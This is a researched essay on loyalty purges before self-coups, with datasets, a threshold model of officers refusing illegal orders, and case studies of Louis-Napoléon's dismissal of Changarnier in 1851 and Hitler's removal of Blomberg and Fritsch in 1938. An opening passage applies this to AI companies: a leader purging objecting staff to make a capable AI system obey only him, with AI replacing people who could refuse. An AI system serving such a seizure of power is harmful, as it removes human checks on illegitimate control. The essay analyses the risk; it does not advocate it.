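# Loyalty purges before self-coups, and whether a purge of objecting AI staff would be visible

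## Self-coups and the people who can refuse to carry them out

In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office rapidly and illegally seizes extra power, usually at the expense of the legislature or the courts. The Spanish word for it, *autogolpe*, became common among political scientists after 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended parts of the constitution and ruled by decree. The practice is much older. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the elected president of France, used the army against the National Assembly in 1851. In 2021, President Kais Saied of Tunisia froze the parliament, dismissed the prime minister and later rewrote the constitution.

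No leader can carry out a self-coup alone, because soldiers, police, lawyers and civil servants have to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse. A potential refuser is someone whose cooperation is needed for a seizure of power and who might withhold it. A purge is the removal of officers or officials because their loyalty is in doubt, whether by dismissal, forced retirement, transfer or arrest. Several rulers purged or bypassed potential refusers before a self-coup. They did some of this in public, so outsiders had at least a chance to recognize it as a warning.

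The question now also applies to AI companies because a fairly small number of their employees control how very capable systems behave. A leader who wanted such a system to obey only him would first have to get past the staff who object. The question is pressing because AI systems may take over work that soldiers, officials and engineers do today, which would leave fewer people who could refuse.

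### What counts as a self-coup

In an ordinary military coup, officers or other insiders try to throw out the head of government, whereas a self-coup is carried out by the head of government. This matters for anyone looking for data, because much of the research on coups excludes self-coups by design. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list of coups is a standard one, do not count an event as a coup if the chief executive stayed in office, for example.

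A self-coup is harder to distinguish from gradual democratic erosion. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) contrasts the self-coup with what political scientists call executive aggrandizement, in which a leader weakens the checks on his power step by step and by mostly legal means. He might have a compliant majority pass the laws, use a crisis to justify emergency powers, or hold a referendum to open the way to a new constitution. The result may be much the same, but a self-coup is faster, breaks the law, and involves the use or threat of force.

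The most comprehensive count is in *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024), which combines eight earlier datasets with new research and identifies 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. To qualify, an event had to be sudden and illegal, and the incumbent had to take a direct part in it. Another 90 events, more than a third of those considered, did not fully meet these criteria, which suggests that borderline cases are common.

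Zhu (2024), in *Autocoups Redefined*, argues that the defining act of an autocoup is illegitimately extending a leader's term. A president who grabs powers from the courts but leaves on schedule has therefore not staged one. This definition is narrower than Goldsmith's about the leader's aim but broader about the method, since Zhu counts every extension that benefits the incumbent, even when it looks legal. Zhu's list includes Cameroon's abolition of presidential term limits in 2008. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, two political scientists who described their own dataset in Asia Times in December 2024, exclude such cases. They saw the 2017 decision by Bolivia's courts to let Evo Morales run again as a blow to democracy but not a self-coup, because the procedure was constitutional.

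Counts of autocoups differ even between works by the same author. Zhu's working paper lists 110 from 1945 to 2023, of which 87 succeeded. Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024), covers the same years but lists 83, of which 64 succeeded.

| List | Period | What it counts | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | Sudden, illegal power grabs by incumbents | 147 |
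| Zhu, working paper | 1945–2023 | Extensions of a leader's own term | 110 |
| Zhu, thesis | 1945–2023 | Extensions of a leader's own term | 83 |
| Chin and Wright | 1945–2024 | Self-coup attempts by elected leaders only | 46 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | 1951–2021 | Attacks by the executive on another branch | 31 |

Researchers disagree even about how often self-coups succeed. Chin and Wright report that more than four in five attempts by elected leaders succeed, while Pion-Berlin and colleagues found that only two of seven attempts in presidential democracies did. Seven cases are very few, and Chin and Wright also include attacks on opposition parties and interference with elections, which probably explains part of the gap. The classification of individual events is also unsettled. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, whose coup dataset was used to produce the count of 31,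 codes the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 as both a coup by dissidents and a self-coup, and it has downgraded a Brazilian event of December 2022 from an attempt to a conspiracy. Any claim that "most self-coups follow a purge" would therefore depend heavily on whose list of self-coups it used.

### Whose cooperation the leader needs

A president who wants to close the parliament tonight and rule by decree from tomorrow depends on people who can refuse at each step. Somebody has to draft the decree and find a legal basis for it, or something that looks like one. Commanders have to order troops out of their barracks, and the officers below them have to obey. Police have to keep legislators out of the building and perhaps arrest a few. The next morning, civil servants have to treat the decrees as law and spend money under them, and judges have to let them stand.

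Because the plan is illegal, the president depends even more on other people. Pion-Berlin and colleagues point out that a president may have no force of his own, and that parliaments and courts will not voluntarily comply with an unconstitutional order. He needs accomplices, who may be soldiers but also party leaders, legislators, judges or groups of private citizens.

Some of the posts that matter in a self-coup are civilian. After losing the 2020 election, Donald Trump pressed Justice Department officials to assert that the vote was irregular, state officials to reopen their counts, and finally the vice president to set the results aside. The effort depended on these officials, though none of them commanded troops. *Functionaries of Repression*, a 2025 study, describes more generally how civilian officials restrict political life without violence, for example by enforcing regulations unevenly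 or putting procedural obstacles in the way of voters.

Lawyers' opinions can affect whether an officer's refusal is seen as following the law or intervening in politics. Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, quotes a Tunisian general looking back on the order to shut the parliament in 2021: "To say 'no, this is unconstitutional' would have been intervention into the political arena." Grewal argues that officers cannot be expected to rule on the constitution by themselves, and that defence ministries should have legal offices and a way to refer doubtful orders to judges. A legal adviser who is prepared to call an order unlawful gives a hesitant general grounds to refuse, and installing a compliant adviser can remove those grounds without anyone having to replace the general.

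Still, the army's support usually matters most. Pion-Berlin and colleagues examined nine self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic. They found that every president who managed to shut another branch of government had the military's support, and that all but one of those who failed lacked it. The exception was El Salvador in 2020, where President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to force through a loan, then backed down after a Supreme Court ruling.

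The pattern does not quite show that an army's refusal makes a self-coup fail, because armies may also desert presidents who are already losing. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to remove the entire Supreme Court. Congress voted to depose him some weeks later, and the military withdrew its support and escorted him from the palace only after that vote.

Grewal finds that weaker and apolitical militaries go along with self-coups more often than powerful, politicized ones, partly because a neglected army is easy to win over, and partly because apolitical officers have learned to obey civilians and regard refusal as meddling. Powerful, politicized militaries tend to stage coups of their own and are willing to refuse a president, as those of Guatemala did in 1993 and Indonesia in 2001. If Grewal is right, a president with a thoroughly professional army may not need to purge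 it.

### Why each refusal depends on the others

An officer who receives an illegal order faces a personal risk as well as a moral choice. He may go to prison if he refuses and the self-coup succeeds, or if he obeys and it fails. Let *R* be what he loses if he refuses and the attempt succeeds, *O* what he loses if he obeys and it fails, and *p* his estimate of the probability that it will fail. If he considers only his own safety, he refuses when *pO* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, that is, when *p* exceeds *R*/(*R* + *O*). If *R* is three times *O*, he needs to be more than 75% sure that the attempt will fail.

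But *p* depends largely on what the other officers do, and they are making the same calculation about him. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of military coups on this mutual dependence. As Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarizes it, a coup attempt is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". The side that convinces everybody it is about to win does win, even if it has the weaker army or the less popular cause. This is why plotters used to head for the radio station. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how hard it is for people on the ground to tell which side is winning, and how dangerous a wrong guess is for them.

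Singh studied attempts to overthrow governments, so applying those findings to self-coups takes a further step. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* supplies much of that step with a formal model in which a leader orders his own agents to repress a strong opposition. Agents who expect their colleagues to disobey will disobey too, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to give the order. The most effective refusals therefore leave no trace in any dataset, because the leader never gives the order.

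An officer's principles also affect his decision. If he values keeping his oath as much as he fears being caught on the losing side, he adds another *O* to the case for refusing. With the same three-to-one ratio of penalties, he now refuses once the chance of failure passes 50%. Officers like this have more influence than their number suggests, because they refuse first.

In a hypothetical self-coup, five commanders must decide whether to obey. The most principled will refuse whatever the others do, the second will refuse if he sees one refusal, the third if he sees two, and so on. The first refuses, the second follows, and soon all five have refused. If a loyalist who will never refuse replaces the first commander, the second sees no refusal and obeys, and so do the other three. All five obey, although only one was replaced. Real officers do not have such exact thresholds, and they know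 only partly what the others are choosing, but the example shows how a very small purge could decide the outcome.

The posts most worth controlling are therefore those that other officers watch. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) examined 477 military coups and coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 and found that attempts led from the top of the hierarchy were much more likely to succeed than those led from the middle or lower ranks. This fits the coordination argument, though senior officers also have more troops and better information, which could also help explain their success. High rank does not guarantee success. The Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB helped lead the coup of August 1991, which collapsed within days.

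### What a ruler can do about a potential refuser

The direct way to deal with a senior official who would refuse is to remove him. This takes the decision away from him and shows everyone below him what happens to people who refuse. But a dismissal at the top usually makes the news, can alarm colleagues who had suspected nothing, and leaves the official's former subordinates in place.

A ruler can more quietly bypass a doubtful general by giving a loyal officer a key command or a new post through which orders can pass, which leaves the general with his title but not his function. The ruler may end up with less able commanders, a problem that researchers discuss as the loyalty–competence trade-off. Promotion can also win over people already in place. Before his self-coup, Saied made a military doctor minister of health and promoted top officers to ranks that such officers had rarely held,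 which Grewal counts among the reasons the army obeyed.

He can also create a rival force or use an existing one, such as a presidential guard, an intelligence service with its own armed units or a party militia. Pion-Berlin and colleagues see the crowd of 6 January 2021 in a similar role, since the attempt relied on civilian outsiders and the armed forces never backed it.

Finally, the ruler can hide the plan from people who might refuse to carry it out. An officer who learns of it an hour beforehand has no time to consult a lawyer or call his colleagues. But secrecy also prevents the ruler from lining up support, and people he surprises may guess that he is going to lose. Chin and Wright thought it very unusual that President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in 2024 apparently without his party leaders' prior backing.

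Outsiders are more likely to notice a removal than a string of odd promotions, and they can't detect a well-kept secret.

### Defensive and enabling purges

Coup-proofing is what a ruler does to make the armed forces less willing or able to resist or overthrow him, and purges are among the most common methods. A purge is defensive if it is meant to keep the ruler from being overthrown, and enabling if it is meant to ensure that people will obey orders they might otherwise refuse. Only an enabling purge points to a coming self-coup, but the two can look identical on the day of the dismissal. One purge can also serve both purposes, since a general with enough troops to overthrow a president also has enough to block his self-coup.

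The choice of victims is a clue to the ruler's motive. A purge meant to prevent a coup should target people who could lead one, above all commanders with soldiers near the capital. Government lawyers, election officials and police administrators cannot overthrow a ruler, so when the ruler starts to replace them as well, fear of a coup becomes a weaker explanation.

The timing of a purge is of limited help in telling whether a ruler is guarding against a coup or preparing a self-coup. Jun Sudduth, in the notes to *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, argues that rulers become less likely to start coup-proofing as the danger of a coup grows, whereas most scholars have assumed that they do it when the danger is high. Sudduth's argument makes sense if officers who see a purge coming might strike first. It would also mean that rulers purge when they feel fairly safe, which is when they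 are in a good position to try a self-coup. A purge in calm times could therefore have either motive.

To judge what a particular purge could have told people at the time, one needs answers to six questions:

1. Whom did the ruler remove or bypass, and what could that person have blocked?
2. What method did he use, and what was the pretext, meaning the stated reason where it differed from the real one?
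3. How long was the lead time, the interval between the visible removal and the seizure of power?
4. What was public at the time, as opposed to what came out later in trials, memoirs and archives?
5. How did contemporaries read it?
6. Who still refused when the order came?

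## France, 1851: the dismissal of General Changarnier

Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I, won the French presidency by a large margin in December 1848. The republic's new constitution barred him from standing again when his four-year term ended. He could choose his own ministers, but one of them had to countersign almost everything else he did. He could not dissolve the National Assembly, and the Assembly could remove him only for high treason, which included obstructing its meetings. According to *Le coup d'État du 2 décembre 1851* (Anceau 2009), the president and the Assembly had so little power over each other that any serious quarrel risked making France ungovernable.

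From May 1849 monarchists dominated the Assembly, and they distrusted the president. He wanted to stay in office, and the lawful way to do so was to amend the constitution, which required three votes a month apart, each with a three-quarters majority. On 19 July 1851 the members voted 446 to 278 in favour, 97 votes short of that majority. According to Anceau, the president first showed himself open to a coup in early August. He had dismissed Changarnier, the general best placed to stop him, about seven months earlier.

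### A general with two commands

Nicolas Changarnier commanded both the regular troops in Paris and the city's National Guard, a part-time citizen militia. He opposed closing the Assembly by force, and nobody could easily do it while he held both posts.

Changarnier might have refused to support a coup, but he was hardly a man of constitutional scruples. Anceau reports that he and several conservative politicians had proposed three times that Louis-Napoléon seize power and restore his uncle's Empire, and that the president refused each time. The two men then fell out. At a military review at Satory on 10 October 1850, cavalrymen shouted "Vive l'Empereur!" as they rode past the president. Changarnier published an order reminding soldiers that they were not allowed to express political opinions under arms. He offered to help the alarmed majority in the Assembly, and even suggested imprisoning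 the president in the fortress of Vincennes. On 3 January 1851 he publicly assured the Assembly of his support, and the president decided to dismiss him.

For several days Louis-Napoléon could not find a minister willing to countersign the dismissal, but he removed Changarnier before the middle of the month.

Émile Ollivier, who later served Louis-Napoléon as his chief minister, argues in *L'Empire libéral* (1897) that the purge was defensive, meant to ward off a coup that the Assembly was preparing against the president. Ollivier was sympathetic to the president, but the Vincennes proposal gives his argument some support. Anceau also finds no source showing that the president was planning a coup at the start of 1851, although his associates Persigny and Morny were urging him to carry one out. Most likely, he dismissed Changarnier in January to remove a dangerous rival and realized in August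 that the dismissal had also removed an obstacle to a coup of his own.

### Thiers's warning

Adolphe Thiers, a former prime minister and a leader of the monarchist majority, spoke in the Assembly on 17 January without waiting for proof of a plan. He said that France had two powers, the executive and the legislature, and that if the legislature gave way now there would be only one. In Ollivier's account, he ended with the words "l'Empire est fait" (the Empire is made). The Spectator, reporting the debate to British readers a week later, translated this as "the Empire will be upon us".

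Thiers was reasoning from public facts. There had been the shouting at Satory, and General Neumayer had already lost his post because, Thiers said, he would have suppressed it. Now Changarnier had lost his commands after forbidding such shouting.

The Assembly responded the next day with a vote of no confidence in the ministers, which passed by 415 to 286. The motion did not mention Changarnier, because the monarchists had to drop a committee's proposed tribute to him to win republican votes. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), Karl Marx notes that this was absurd, since the dismissal was the only thing the ministers had done that the republicans approved of. Changarnier had treated the left harshly for years. General Cavaignac, the most prominent republican in the debate, told the Assembly that his party faced two adversaries and found it hard to choose between them.

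The Assembly used its main power against ministers whom the president could replace. They resigned, he appointed others from outside the Assembly, and Changarnier stayed dismissed. In June the socialist writer Pierre-Joseph Proudhon wrote in a letter that the dismissal had greatly raised the president's standing with the public.

### Finding a loyal general in Algeria

Louis-Napoléon still did not have a reliable army. Ollivier writes that the president trusted the soldiers and junior officers in Paris but not all their generals, some of whom were republicans and others loyal to Changarnier or the exiled Orléans princes. He therefore began quietly replacing units he doubted with ones under friendly commanders. His aide Émile Fleury, a cavalry officer who had spent about twelve years in Africa, advised him which regiments to move.

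Fleury also found the general who was to lead them. Several of France's best-known commanders, who had made their names in the conquest of Algeria, now opposed the president, so Fleury looked among the less famous men still serving there. He proposed Jacques Leroy de Saint-Arnaud, his former superior, who commanded a brigade at Constantine. Saint-Arnaud was too junior for a high post in Paris, so Fleury suggested that the president send him to subdue the region of Little Kabylia. Friendly newspapers would magnify his victories, and the president could then promote him and call him to the capital.

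The president agreed, and the expedition was settled at the end of March. Fleury was to join it, officially to follow the operations but in reality to sound out Saint-Arnaud. According to Ollivier, Fleury was to secure Saint-Arnaud's loyalty for whatever events required, without proposing a coup. The presidency was so short of money that it struggled to borrow the 6,000 francs Fleury needed for horses and other expenses.

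Supporters of the coup later boasted of this policy. The republican journalist Ténot quotes one of them, P. Mayer, in *Paris in December, 1851*. Mayer wrote that after Changarnier's recall a younger and more devoted generation had taken over from its "scrupulous and constitutional elders". He openly describes promotion based on loyalty, though he was writing after the coup had succeeded and had reason to make it look well planned.

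The top command in Paris was harder to fill. General Baraguey d'Hilliers resigned from it, and General de Castellane, called from Lyon on 11 July to succeed him, persuaded the president to leave him in Lyon. The post went to General Bernard Magnan, who held it by 20 August, when the plotters met at Saint-Cloud, outside Paris, and settled on a coup. Only about ten men knew of it, including Magnan, the prefect of police Pierre Carlier, and Saint-Arnaud, who now commanded a division in Paris.

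The plotters first planned to act during the Assembly's holiday, but called it off about two weeks beforehand. Carlier had been indiscreet, and Saint-Arnaud made difficulties. The Spectator's *The Story of the Coup d'Etat* (1884), a review of the memoirs of Carlier's successor, adds that Saint-Arnaud thought the plan badly conceived and doubted Carlier's firmness and loyalty. Carlier therefore lost his post even though he was in the plot. His replacement, Charlemagne de Maupas, was a young prefect from Toulouse. On 22 July, three days after the failed vote on the constitution, Maupas had written to the president urging him to bypass the Assembly and appeal to the country. He took over the Paris police on 26 October, the same day Saint-Arnaud became minister of war.

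| Date in 1851 | Change | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | Changarnier loses both Paris commands | Nearly 11 months |
| Between 11 July and 20 August | Magnan receives the Army of Paris | 15 to 21 weeks |
| 26 October | Saint-Arnaud becomes minister of war | 37 days |
| 26 October | Maupas replaces Carlier as prefect of police | 37 days |
| 30 November | A new commander takes over the National Guard | 2 days |

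Of these events, Changarnier's dismissal came longest before the coup and was the most ambiguous. It had a plausible defensive motive, but by late October the president had also replaced the minister of war and the head of the Paris police, and self-defence was becoming a weaker explanation. The reviewer of Maupas's memoirs argues that Changarnier lost his chance of restoring the monarchy on the day he lost his command, so the president "had no excuse for resorting to violence" afterwards. This is probably too strong, since Anceau reports that some members on the right were preparing to arrest the president in November.

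### The questors' proposal

With Saint-Arnaud as minister of war, the Assembly could no longer count on the ministry to protect it. In November the questors, the members responsible for the Assembly's administration and security, proposed giving its president the right to call on troops, and on any other authority he needed, without going through the minister.

The Assembly rejected the proposal on 17 November because most of the left voted against it. The republican Michel de Bourges said that the people were an "invisible sentinel" guarding the nation's representatives. His colleague Jules Favre told the monarchists that if they believed the president was conspiring, they should indict him, and if they were only pretending to believe it, they were conspiring against the Republic themselves. Anceau thinks Favre had a point, given the right's plans to arrest the president. Many republicans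 feared that a monarchist majority with its own troops would use them to bring back a king.

The proposal probably would not have saved the Assembly anyway. The plotters had decided to strike at once if it passed. Maupas's memoirs describe a plan to call out half the Paris garrison and surround the Assembly's building, using only regiments known to be loyal to the president in case Changarnier came out and appealed to the soldiers. A legal right to summon troops is of little use if the officers summoned owe their posts to the other side. The measure might have had more effect in January, before the president changed the commanders.

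The vote also made people less watchful. Most observers thought the president would stay quiet until the new year because he had got what he wanted. Ténot writes that the public had heard so many false rumours of a coup that it had stopped believing them. At least one rumour may have been well founded, since the plotters had a real plan in September, but they dropped it, and outsiders could not tell a cancelled coup from a false alarm.

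### The night of 1–2 December

In the last days of November the preparations became partly visible. Saint-Arnaud sent the troops circulars on the duty of passive obedience. On 26 November Magnan told the twenty generals under him to be ready. The president then appointed Vieyra chief of staff of the National Guard, with the task of keeping it from assembling. The Guard's commander, General Perrot, was on bad terms with Vieyra and resigned at once. Ténot says people noticed the change but misunderstood it.

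On the evening of 1 December, a few hours before the coup began, the president held his usual Monday reception. Morny, who had planned the operation in detail, showed himself at the opera. According to a memoir that Ténot quotes, a woman there asked him what he would do when the president swept out the Assembly, and he joked that he would try to be near the handle of the broom.

After a last meeting at the palace at about ten o'clock, Saint-Arnaud returned to his ministry and Morny took over the Ministry of the Interior. Maupas called in the 48 police commissioners of Paris one at a time, told them that there was a plot, and ordered them to arrest leading opposition figures. One refused, and Maupas had him locked up. Seeing the commissioners separately made it less likely that one refusal would lead to others.

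Two hours later Magnan's troops occupied the main points of the city. The police arrested 78 people, most of them asleep, including Thiers, Cavaignac and Changarnier. The director of the National Printing Works was in the plot but his workmen were not, so he gave them the president's proclamations to set in fragments. The posters were up by about half past six.

Some people did refuse to support the coup, but most of them commanded no soldiers. About 300 members of the Assembly met in a nearby town hall, voted to depose the president and gave General Oudinot command of the army. Ténot reproduces a record of the meeting. In it, Oudinot questions a sub-lieutenant from the troops outside, who confirms that he has his orders and is waiting for further instructions from his own chief. One battalion commander of the National Guard came to offer his services. Troops soon arrested 220 members. The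 judges of the High Court met on their own initiative to try the president, but were expelled from their courtroom. Several prominent men objected when they found their names on the president's decrees, and most others waited to see who would win.

On 3 December republican deputies called Parisians to the barricades, which the army stormed the next afternoon. About a hundred demonstrators and bystanders died in one burst of firing on the boulevards. Uprisings followed in 27 departments, and the army put them down within weeks. Ténot concludes that the army and the police alone carried out the coup. The president had replaced the chiefs of both beforehand.

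### Why the warning did not stop the coup

Thiers saw where events were leading, although he may have been wrong about what the president intended in January. Louis-Napoléon had done nothing illegal by then, and his dismissal of Changarnier carried a minister's signature. The Assembly could depose him only for treason, and he did not plainly commit treason until the morning of the coup, when his police were already arresting the Assembly's leaders.

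The evidence that might have united the president's opponents was secret. Newspapers reported the dismissals, the appointments and the debates, but not Fleury's mission to Algeria, the meeting at Saint-Cloud or Maupas's letter of July. These became known through memoirs and histories, some published more than thirty years later. Until then people had to judge his intentions from his appointments, and they tended to judge according to their party.

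It did not help that the men who gave the warning, Thiers and Changarnier, had an interest in the matter. Both were monarchists, and Changarnier had himself offered to overthrow the constitution. A republican could believe what Thiers said about the president and still not want Changarnier back in command of Paris.

The Assembly had also lost much of the public support that Michel de Bourges was relying on. In May 1850 its majority, with the president's agreement, had taken the vote away from the poorest citizens. In October 1851 the president proposed to give it back, and the Assembly refused. His posters on 2 December announced that the Assembly was dissolved and universal male suffrage restored. Even Victor Hugo, one of his fiercest opponents, admitted that Parisians at first received the news with indifference or satisfaction.

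## Germany, 1938: the removal of Blomberg and Fritsch

Unlike Louis-Napoléon, who dismissed Changarnier before a self-coup, Adolf Hitler had no need of one when he removed the two most senior men in the German armed forces in early 1938, because he had already been a dictator for years. Parliament had given him the power to make laws without it in March 1933, and he also became head of state when President Hindenburg died in August 1934. The armed forces were the one institution that could still refuse him. *Herr Hitler and the Generals*, a Spectator editorial of 11 February 1938, noted that for five years they alone had had the material power to overthrow him. The purge came before a move towards war, which began when German troops entered Austria on 12 March.

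Field Marshal Werner von Blomberg was minister of war and, under a 1935 law, commanded all three services. Colonel General Werner von Fritsch commanded the army. Neither opposed the regime. *Die Blomberg-Fritsch-Krise* (Hermann 2011) follows the affair through the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and lists what Blomberg had done to bring the forces into line. He had put Nazi emblems on their uniforms, applied the regime's racial rules to the forces, and had every soldier swear personal obedience to Hitler.

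Fritsch was less accommodating, although letters and notes that became available in the 1970s show that he was an antisemite who considered himself a good National Socialist. He mainly objected to Nazi Party influence inside the army and to the armed units of the SS, the party's own force under Heinrich Himmler. In a private note of 1 February 1938, *Werner von Fritsch Reflects on the Relationship between the SS and the Wehrmacht*, he wrote that almost every senior officer felt spied on by the SS. He also recalled that Hindenburg had forced his appointment on Hitler in 1934.

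### The meeting of 5 November 1937

On 5 November 1937, Hitler told a small group about his plans for war. The group included Blomberg, Fritsch, Admiral Erich Raeder of the navy, Hermann Göring of the air force and the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath. Hitler's military adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach, wrote up the discussion five days later.

According to Hossbach's *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (1937), Hitler said that Germany needed more land, could get it only by force, and had to act by 1943–45 at the latest. He would act sooner, perhaps as early as 1938, if civil strife paralysed the French army or France went to war with another country. His first targets would be Austria and Czechoslovakia.

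Blomberg and Fritsch replied that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. Fritsch estimated that a war with Italy would tie down only about twenty French divisions in the Alps, leaving France stronger than Germany on their common border. Blomberg said that Germany's western fortifications were worth little and that the Czech fortifications would make an attack very difficult. Neurath doubted that a war between Italy and the western powers was as near as Hitler assumed. Hitler repeated that he was convinced Britain would stay out.

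None of them objected to a war of conquest as such. Fritsch had already ordered a study of how to overcome the Czech fortifications, and in December Blomberg changed the plan so that the attack could begin before Germany was fully armed. Blomberg was therefore a potential refuser mainly because he might say a war was too risky, and so far he had always given way.

Wright and Stafford point out in *A Blueprint for World War?* that the service chiefs had sought the meeting because a shortage of steel was holding up rearmament. Hitler had not called it to test anyone's loyalty, but he already thought his commanders timid. Blomberg had been nervous when German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936. When Spanish Republican aircraft bombed a German warship in May 1937, Blomberg and Raeder proposed little more than a protest, and Goebbels noted that Hitler was very disappointed. Three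 days before the November meeting, Goebbels wrote that Hitler was furious about monarchist leanings in the armed forces and that the officers wanted "a state within a state".

### A marriage and a false charge

On 12 January 1938 Blomberg, a widower of 59, married Margreth Gruhn, who was about 35 years younger, with Hitler and Göring as witnesses. Count Helldorf, the head of the Berlin police, then found a file on her and passed it to Göring, who took it to Hitler on the evening of 24 January. She had posed for pornographic photographs in 1931 and had been on the police register of prostitutes for years.

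The marriage broke the rules for officers, and senior generals thought Blomberg had to leave office. Hitler might have kept him if Blomberg had annulled the marriage at once, but he stayed with his wife. Blomberg resigned on 26 or 27 January, and Hitler sent the couple abroad.

Fritsch was the obvious successor, but Hitler now also had a file on him. It went back to November 1933, when a blackmailer named Otto Schmidt saw a retired cavalry captain, Achim von Frisch, with a male prostitute in Berlin. Schmidt extorted 2,500 marks from the captain. After his arrest, Schmidt gave the police more than a hundred names, hoping for better treatment, and probably in 1936 he identified the man he had blackmailed as General von Fritsch. Hitler heard of this in the summer of 1936 and ordered the file destroyed, but Reinhard Heydrich, Himmler's deputy, kept it in a safe.

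Hossbach warned Fritsch of the accusation on 25 January, and Fritsch called it a lie. The next day Hitler brought Schmidt to the Chancellery, where Schmidt said he recognized Fritsch. Fritsch gave his word of honour that the charge was false. When asked what could have started the story, he mentioned giving free lunches to two boys from the Hitler Youth, and Hitler took this as further evidence against him. The Gestapo questioned Fritsch for four hours without getting a confession. Hitler dismissed Hossbach by telephone on 28 January and made Fritsch resign on 3 February, before any court had heard the case.

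A sexual scandal is an effective pretext because it isolates the victim. If Hitler had dismissed Fritsch for doubting his war plans or resisting the SS, other generals might have seen a threat to themselves. Homosexual acts were a crime, and the army expelled officers for them, so a colleague who defended Fritsch risked defending a guilty man. Raeder at first believed the charge. When officers later asked whether he would support countermeasures, he reportedly answered that this was purely a matter for the army.

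### The announcements of 4 February

On the evening of 4 February, Hitler announced that he was taking personal command of all the armed forces. He abolished the War Ministry and created the Oberkommando der Wehrmacht (OKW), or High Command of the Armed Forces, under General Wilhelm Keitel. Ribbentrop replaced Neurath as foreign minister. Walther Funk, a loyal Nazi, became minister of economics, and General Walther von Brauchitsch took over the army.

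Hitler had been supreme commander since 1934, but only as head of state, and his orders had gone through Blomberg. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Hitler Takes Military Command in Drastic Shake Up of Army Government* reported that night that Keitel would use Blomberg's former powers in Hitler's name. Keitel had no authority of his own to command the army, the navy or the air force. Hitler told his ministers on 5 February that he wanted no intermediary between himself and the forces. By abolishing Blomberg's post, he ensured that no later minister could use it to refuse him.

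Neurath kept his rank and became president of a new secret council on foreign policy, which never officially met. He later claimed that he had asked to resign because the November meeting had shocked him. Goebbels described him as "quite broken" by his removal, which hardly fits that claim.

Different sources give different numbers for the wider purge:

- The editors' introduction to Fritsch's note gives 16 senior officers who resigned and 44 whom Hitler transferred. *Werner von Blomberg, Hermann Göring, Werner von Fritsch, and Adolf Hitler*, from the online collection German History in Documents and Images, gives a total of sixty.
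- Hermann gives 16 generals and 51 other officers affected, or 67 in all.
- A New York Times headline of 5 February, reproduced in the dealer's listing *Adolf Hitler becomes Commander-in-Chief*, has 15 generals retired and 25 moved.

The sources roughly agree that 15 or 16 men left, and differ mainly on how many were transferred. The newspaper's lower figure probably covers only generals. About sixty is a reasonable total for departures and transfers combined, though only eight of the men who left, including Blomberg and Fritsch, were army generals.

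The government said it made the wider changes because it wanted younger commanders. But Brauchitsch was only 14 months younger than Fritsch, and in September Hitler was still complaining about old and "calcified" generals.

### Did Hitler plan the removals?

Many historians have thought that Hitler decided to remove Blomberg and Fritsch after they objected to his plans in November, and that he used the scandals as pretexts. Harold Deutsch, for example, argued that Hitler was removing the main obstacles to a policy of unlimited aggression. In 1994 Karl-Heinz Janßen and Fritz Tobias challenged this view in *Der Sturz der Generäle* (The Fall of the Generals). They attributed the removals to a trivial scandal and a police blunder, and denied that there was any political motive.

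Blomberg's case supports them. Hitler would hardly have been a witness at the wedding if he had known that the bride's past would come out. He also seems to have had no plan for what would follow. After Hitler turned down both Fritsch and Göring as successors, Blomberg himself proposed that Hitler take command. Goebbels made a similar suggestion on 27 January. Hitler decided that day to take command, but he took another week to choose a new head of the army.

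*Der Sturz der Generäle*, by Janßen and Tobias, argues that Blomberg's fall led to Fritsch's. According to Merglen's (1996) favourable review, the photographs reminded Hitler of the accusation against Fritsch that he had dismissed in 1936. Hitler wanted to avoid a second embarrassment, and a hasty investigation and a very confident witness misled him.

Hermann accepts that Blomberg brought about his own fall, but regards the charge against Fritsch as a pretext, partly because Hitler overlooked similar allegations against other people. Hitler had known since at least 1932 that Ernst Röhm, the head of the party's storm troopers, was homosexual, and still made him a minister. In March 1937 he forbade any investigation of rumours about Funk, and he promoted Funk to minister on the same evening that he announced Fritsch's departure. Funk also had a strong reason to stay loyal, because Hitler could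 have had him prosecuted at any time.

The comparison shows that Hitler had a choice, but does not prove he knew the charge was false. The evidence against Funk was only rumour, whereas Schmidt claimed to recognize Fritsch in person. Hitler may also have been more anxious about scandal after Blomberg's marriage than he was a year earlier. Still, he believed a convicted blackmailer over the head of the army and forced Fritsch out before anyone had checked the story properly.

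The Gestapo may have known that the accusation against Fritsch was false. At Fritsch's trial, a Gestapo inspector testified under oath that he had visited Captain von Frisch on 15 January and looked into his bank withdrawals the same day. If so, the Gestapo had found the real victim of the blackmail eleven days before Hitler brought Schmidt face to face with Fritsch. Janßen and Tobias think the inspector got the date wrong or answered carelessly, but Hermann finds this unconvincing. Himmler had a motive, since Fritsch had opposed the expansion of the armed SS, and Göring wanted Blomberg's job. But even if the Gestapo concealed the truth, that would not show that Hitler was part of the plot.

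Hitler's distress also does not settle whether the crisis surprised him, though some historians take it as proof that it did. Goebbels repeatedly described him as pale and shaken. On 31 January Hitler wept in front of Goebbels about the failure of his ideals, but at lunch the same day, in a larger group, he chatted as if nothing had happened.

Goebbels also wrote that day that a big reshuffle would hide the true background, probably the accusations about Blomberg's wife and Fritsch, behind a "wall of fog". If he was right, Hitler removed or reassigned some of the sixty officers partly to make two awkward departures look like part of a general reform. An outsider could easily have seen a single political plan in changes he made for several reasons.

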